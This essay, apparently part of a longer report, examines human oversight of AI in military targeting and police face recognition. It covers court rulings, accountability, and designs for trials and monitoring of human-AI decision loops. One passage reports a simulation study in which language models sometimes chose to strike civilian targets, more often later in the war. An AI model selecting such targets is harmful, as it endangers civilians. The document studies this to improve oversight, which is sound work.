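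On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest lawsuit over a face recognition match. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found that qualified immunity, which often protects officials from lawsuits, didn't shield the detective at this stage.

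On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win, so the judge has not decided that Kilmer is liable. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can still contest the facts. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling, though they may find it persuasive.

The ruling also bears on what detectives tell a judge. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that a judge would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who approves a warrant is also a human reviewer, but depends on the detective to disclose that the evidence consisted only of a face match.

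The ruling leaves open how much corroboration is enough and whether a witness's choice from a lineup would count when the software had picked out the suspect.

#### Britain's plans

The EU's AI Act doesn't bind British police, and Britain has no statute specifically about police facial recognition. Forces rely on their common-law powers, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework, covering when police may use the technology, who should authorise it and how a regulator should oversee it.

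Authorisation would control which searches take place, but it wouldn't by itself stop investigators from treating a match as more than a lead, as inspectors found some doing in 2026. A new law could help more by requiring independent verification before an arrest.

### Meaningful human control

Some scholars would replace "human in the loop" with "meaningful human control", the idea that people must have enough understanding, time and power to determine what a system does. The term has no agreed definition. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, supports it as the standard for AI in targeting and cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is responsible for it and has enough time to deliberate.

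DiNapoli first objects that the boundaries of "the loop" are arbitrary. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is defined as driving the car, but on the loop if it is defined as keeping a distance from the car ahead. An official could likewise describe a targeting system either way.

He also points out that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person does. An operator of the Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has to certify the target and usually has very little time before the system fires hundreds of rounds. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, would still count as a human in the loop, but the campaign group Article 36 argued in 2014 that such a person isn't exercising meaningful control.

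Meaningful control can also include decisions made long before an attack, such as how engineers design and test a system. This creates a risk that officials will cite careful design as a reason not to check a particular target.

DiNapoli is right that the quality of a person's involvement matters more than where a diagram places that person. But "meaningful" is vague too, and Just Security finds it as ambiguous as "appropriate". DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful control in practice, though in a disjointed way, while others use the same phrase to argue for banning some weapons. The term is useful only when a rule defines it by conditions someone can check, such as whether the reviewer saw recent evidence and could delay the strike.

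### Would a reviewer who approves everything comply?

The table applies each rule to the reviewer who approves everything without opening the evidence, and assumes that no one else has checked it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Would this reviewer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Parties to an armed conflict | No, if a better check was feasible |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, for weapon systems | Probably not, but "appropriate" is undefined |
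| US Senate draft | The Pentagon, if enacted | Unclear; the system could meet the design rules even if the reviewer never used the controls |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Contrary to its aim, but there is no penalty |
| UN experts' report | Nobody yet | No binding duty to break |
| British JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence | Contrary to its principles, but it sets no minimum check |
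| EU Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems; the two-person rule binds users | Possibly; two quick confirmations might look compliant in a log |
| EU ban on relying solely on a match | Police in the EU | No, if the match is the only ground for an arrest |
| Kentucky ruling | The parties to one lawsuit, so far | No, if an arrest rests only on the match |

The clearest failures involve rules about the grounds for a decision. Design rules can require a stop button and a clear display, but they can't ensure that the reviewer uses them. Both kinds of rule are necessary, because an officer can't verify a target if the software hides its sources.

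A commander may reasonably approve every target on a list if analysts have already verified each one with recent evidence. The law of armed conflict doesn't require the last person in the chain to repeat every check. Requiring a minimum number of rejections would therefore be a mistake, as it might lead officers to reject good recommendations just to look careful.

A record of approval is not enough for investigators to enforce any of these rules. The Senate's draft would preserve the data and logic behind target selection, which would help investigators reconstruct an error. They would also need to know which evidence the reviewer opened and whether it was independent of the software. Without that information, an inadequate review is likely to go unnoticed until there is a death or a lawsuit.

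### Who should take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame to protect the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened.

DiNapoli illustrates the argument with the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The crew were confused about which station was steering the ship. The Navy mainly blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, and charged the captain with homicide, though he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the touch-screen steering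 system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to reporting that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or introducing the system faced any known consequences.

The crew did make mistakes, and commanders are responsible for training. But punishing only the people on the bridge gives the designers little reason to fix the screen. The same could happen in targeting if an officer takes the blame for approving a bad recommendation that came with an outdated record and had to be reviewed in 20 seconds.

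The argument for holding someone responsible for a decision to kill is that otherwise nobody will have a reason to resist a bad recommendation. If responsibility is spread among programmers, analysts and suppliers, each can blame another. Just Security argues that an officer, lawyer or commander must remain accountable at the point of approval, because the duty to verify can't pass to an algorithm. A commander who expects to answer for a strike may also insist on better evidence and more reviewers.

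The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that accountability makes people check a system's output. The threat of a court-martial is a much stronger incentive than a reminder in an experiment, but an officer who fears one still can't check evidence that the system doesn't show.

The law also makes some people easier to punish than others. A war crime generally requires intent, so an honest mistake based on old data probably wouldn't qualify. Just Security describes dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge, because it can cover negligence. But that offence applies only to uniformed personnel. If a civilian analyst failed to update a database and a supplier's software repeated the error, the officer who approved the strike might be the only one a court-martial could try for dereliction.

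CNN's later report that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike could strengthen a case for dereliction against them, and it suggests that investigators should look above the officer who gave the final approval. The report falls well short of proving intent, because it doesn't show that the commanders knew the building was a school.

Both sides of this dispute are persuasive if each party is responsible for what it controls. An operator should answer for ignoring evidence that was on the screen, and a supplier for hiding a known fault. The commander should answer for the number of targets, the staffing and the time allowed. If a commander gives one officer 1,000 recommendations to approve in a twelve-hour shift, the officer has about 43 seconds for each, and the commander bears most of the responsibility for poor checks.

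## How can a decision loop be tested?

Software can do its own job correctly and still contribute to a bad decision, so armed forces and police need to test it together with the people who use it. During the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi recounts that one of the men in the vehicle later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the detection would still pass a test of Maven's ability to find vehicles, because there was a vehicle.

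### What a test of the AI alone can show

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three publicly available language models chose targets in an imaginary air war. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on air bases, power stations and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each model.

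| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About a sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and the military, and attacking them can be lawful. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so a model that picked at random would have struck about 42 civilian targets. All three models mostly avoided civilian targets, but none did so reliably. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths. The average for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the war to 27.7 in the last five.

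A force could use such results to choose between models, and the rise over time is a good reason to test long sessions as well as single questions. But Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, because half of its options were strikes. The study had no human players for comparison, and each expected death toll is an average of only three past incidents. Much newer models have since replaced the three that Drinkall tested.

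The benchmark also leaves out the kind of error that destroyed the school in Minab. Its menu describes every target accurately, so an officer can see when a model has picked a refugee camp, and most would presumably refuse to strike it. But the military's database listed the Minab school as a naval facility, so a model that never picks targets labelled as schools could still have recommended striking it.

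More accurate software can lead to worse decisions. Suppose one program makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, but the errors look odd and officers catch 80% of them. Another makes 30 errors, but they look plausible and officers catch 20%. Ten errors get through with the first program and 24 with the second, although the second would score better in a test of the software alone.

### A trial with four arms

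To find out what the people and the software each contribute, a force could put the same cases through four arrangements, which researchers call arms:

| Arm | How it works |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Teams use their usual tools, without AI recommendations |
| AI alone | The software's recommendations count as the final decisions |
| Present loop | Teams use the software as they do now |
| Redesigned loop | Teams use it with the proposed changes, such as recording their own judgement first |

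If the current loop does better than people alone, the AI is helping. If it does worse than the AI alone, the people may be overriding good recommendations more often than they correct bad ones. The published figures from the US Air Force's DASH trials compare the software's plans with people's, so they don't show how well officers choose among the software's plans.

The cases should be recordings of past decisions for which investigators have since established the right answer, using evidence that the teams can't see. Using recordings also makes the AI-alone arm safe, because nobody carries out its decisions. The force should assign teams to the other arms at random and give them equal staff and time. Otherwise a redesigned loop might look better only because it had an extra analyst.

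A team should include everyone who would handle a real case, from analyst to commander, because errors such as the one about the Chinese ship can pass through several people. Each team should probably work in only one arm of the test, since people in one experiment kept hurrying after researchers removed a timer.

The trial should also last as long as a real shift, because a 20-minute test of targeting analysts would reveal little about how they perform in their eighth hour at work. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time.

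The trial needs at least six measures:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | Correct final decisions, as a share of all cases, including those the software passed over |
| Following wrong advice | Wrong recommendations that the team acted on, as a share of all wrong recommendations |
| Rejecting correct advice | Correct recommendations that the team rejected, as a share of all correct recommendations |
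| Errors of omission | Cases needing action that the team missed, as a share of those for which the software raised no alert |
| Decision time | Time from a case's arrival to the final decision, including any wait for a reviewer |
| Severity of harm | Expected harm from wrong actions and failures to act, on a scale fixed before the trial |

People working alone will make some of the same mistakes as the software. Suppose that, in cases the software gets wrong, people working alone give the same wrong answer 12% of the time, and people using the software do so 18% of the time. The software's advice then accounts for only about six of those 18 percentage points. If the force didn't also test people working alone, it would attribute all 18 to automation bias.

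Severity will be the hardest measure to estimate, because one strike on a hospital can outweigh hundreds of minor errors. A trial might include no such strike, or two by chance. Reporting the worst errors individually, as well as the total severity, would therefore help.

### How many decisions does a trial need?

Suppose that a force hopes its redesign will cut the rate of following wrong advice from 18% to 8%. These are roughly the rates for young civilians and cadets in the West Point study. The usual approximation for the number of wrong recommendations needed in each arm is

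*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With 0.18 and 0.08, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 173,

or about 175 to be slightly cautious.

If only 2% of the software's advice is wrong, each arm needs about 8,750 decisions to include 175 wrong recommendations. At four minutes per decision, that is 583 hours of work per arm. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 8% to 4%, takes about 550 wrong recommendations per arm, or 27,500 decisions.

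The formula also assumes that the 175 trials are independent, which they wouldn't be if one careless team handled many of them. Suppose that each team receives ten wrong recommendations and that a tenth of the variation in the results comes from differences between teams. The arm would then need 1.9 times as many trials, or about 333, spread over 34 teams. Giving one officer 175 wrong recommendations would be much easier, but it would show only how that officer behaves.

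### Planting errors on purpose

Testers can run a trial with fewer decisions by deliberately adding wrong recommendations. If 10% of the advice is wrong instead of 2%, each arm needs only 1,750 decisions to include the same 175 errors. But people will probably catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the trial would make both loops look safer than they are. The difference between the loops is probably more reliable than the rate measured for either one, although a redesign that mainly keeps people alert might show its full benefit only when errors are rare.

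Airports have planted errors for decades, using threat image projection to insert a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag during ordinary screening. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners see one message when they find a planted threat and another when they miss it. American screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

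The planted images may also improve the screening itself. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that they make threats less rare and give screeners feedback they hardly ever get from real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* provides more direct evidence from experiments, which found a benefit from scattering similar test images through a search task. Airports have mainly used the technique for training and monitoring, so its effect on finding real bombs is harder to establish.

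The same idea could work for targeting or face searches. If analysts handle 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 are wrong, adding five planted errors a day would produce 175 in five weeks, while raising the share of wrong advice only from 2% to about 2.5%. The planted errors should vary, because if they all involve old photographs, analysts may learn to spot those and still miss a man with the wrong name. A force can also test for errors of omission by showing analysts footage of a known missile launcher with the software's alert suppressed.

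Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial. This could undermine the test, because a screener who spots the odd edges of a pasted-in gun might not spot a real gun.

#### When a test looks real

Realistic tests can also be mistaken for real threats. In 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test. The software failed to respond, and officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, AviationPros reported. No flights departed for more than an hour.

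A similar fault in targeting could kill people. The most convincing planted error would be a false military label on a real civilian building, but it would also be the most dangerous if an order to strike it reached an aircraft. An invented building in the desert would be safer but easier to recognise as a test. Analysts might also dismiss a real warning because they assume it is another test.

Forces should therefore limit planted strikes to simulations or recorded cases, even though staff will know that nobody can die. Planting tests in live work makes more sense for requests for spare parts, or for face searches that use volunteers' photographs. Even then, a separate program should prevent anyone from acting on a planted match, and someone outside the team should be able to identify every test immediately.

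### Monitoring a loop in use

Even a good trial can't anticipate every enemy tactic or software update, so a force also has to monitor the loop after introducing it. The share of recommendations that people override is easy to count but hard to interpret. All three of these loops have an override rate of 2%:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
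|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Good software, reviewer rejects the wrong ones | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Poor software, reviewer with too little time | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

A low rate also wouldn't identify someone like the Israeli officer quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), who reviewed Lavender's targets and felt useless "apart from being a stamp of approval".

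Analysts can test a decision loop by rechecking a random sample of its approvals using new evidence. If they recheck 300 and find no errors, the true error rate among approvals is probably below 1%. That is reassuring if the approvals are for spare parts, but on a list of 1,000 strikes, a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong strikes.

Changes in the override rate are often more informative than its level. If the rate halves in the week after a supplier installs a new language model, the model may have improved, or its explanations may have become more persuasive. A steady fall towards the end of each night shift would suggest that staff are tired.

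#### Logs and near misses

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether Maven had supported this strike. If a log exists, nobody used it to answer the question. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not so far examined the technology behind the targeting.

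A useful log would record the software version, the sources behind each recommendation and their dates, the evidence the reviewer opened, and the final decision. Labelling AI's contribution is feasible, since the US agency that runs Maven's image analysis created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products in 2025.

Near misses should be recorded in the same way. They happen more often than disasters, and the people involved usually survive and can explain what happened. After the Chinese ship episode, for example, investigators should have been able to establish what led someone to question the report and why earlier readers didn't. Staff will report such mistakes only if they don't expect to be punished for every one, so a rise in reports may mean that people trust the process more.

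#### Independent review

Reviewers from outside the unit can question the procedure itself, as well as whether people followed it. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), a Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child but found that the unit had followed standard procedures. If so, the next step should have been to check whether those procedures were good enough. AFRICOM, the command responsible for US operations in most of Africa, said in its 2025 *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* that it had opened a new investigation into an April 2018 strike near El Burr after civil society groups provided information.

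Outside review of American operations now looks weak. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress doesn't have enough detail to know whether a person always takes part in approving strikes, and that he wasn't looking for such detail (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). In a letter about a May 2026 inspector general's report, Crow, Warren and other members of Congress accused the administration of defunding and impeding the Pentagon's work to protect civilians.

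### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Without official data on which strikes used AI, outsiders have to compare the periods before and after a system was introduced. Airwars and The Intercept did this for Somalia in November 2026. In the figures given earlier, alleged US strikes more than doubled in the two years after Maven was introduced, and the minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled.

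The increase in strikes is too large to be chance, but the evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. If the share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from exactly 1 in 7 to exactly 1 in 5, the increase would be about six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. An increase of that size, or a slightly larger one, could easily be due to chance.

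Another possible explanation is that the rules for strikes were loosened shortly before Maven. The old rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. President Trump's administration also let less senior commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically".

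Official counts suggest that the faster pace began before Maven arrived. AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties* lists 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in early 2019, for a total of 110. *U.S. Africa Command Statement on Amnesty International Report* gives the same total for the period since June 2017. Nearly all the 2017 strikes therefore seem to have occurred in the last seven months of the year, at about five a month. The average was about four a month in 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia.

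The pace of strikes rose again in early 2019, so Maven may have contributed later. More strikes would fit its purpose, which was partly to find targets faster. Its effect on accuracy is even less clear. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that early Maven models detected less than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, but their developers had trained them on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so they may have done better there.

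A before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules. A better study would compare units that received Maven at different times while following the same rules, or similar strikes carried out with and without it. The Pentagon would have to release, or perhaps first create, a record of which strikes involved Maven.

The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon. Palantir, which joined Project Maven after Google withdrew in 2018, replied that the project's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. In 2019, AFRICOM told Amnesty that it had intelligence unavailable to outside groups and that none of the strikes Amnesty had asked about had killed or injured a civilian, but its later review found civilian casualties.

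Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the United States has confirmed five deaths. Five confirmed deaths in nearly two decades are too few to show whether strikes became more or less dangerous to civilians after Maven was introduced. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Outsiders will find the current campaign, which has included at least 104 strikes in 2026, harder to study because of this.
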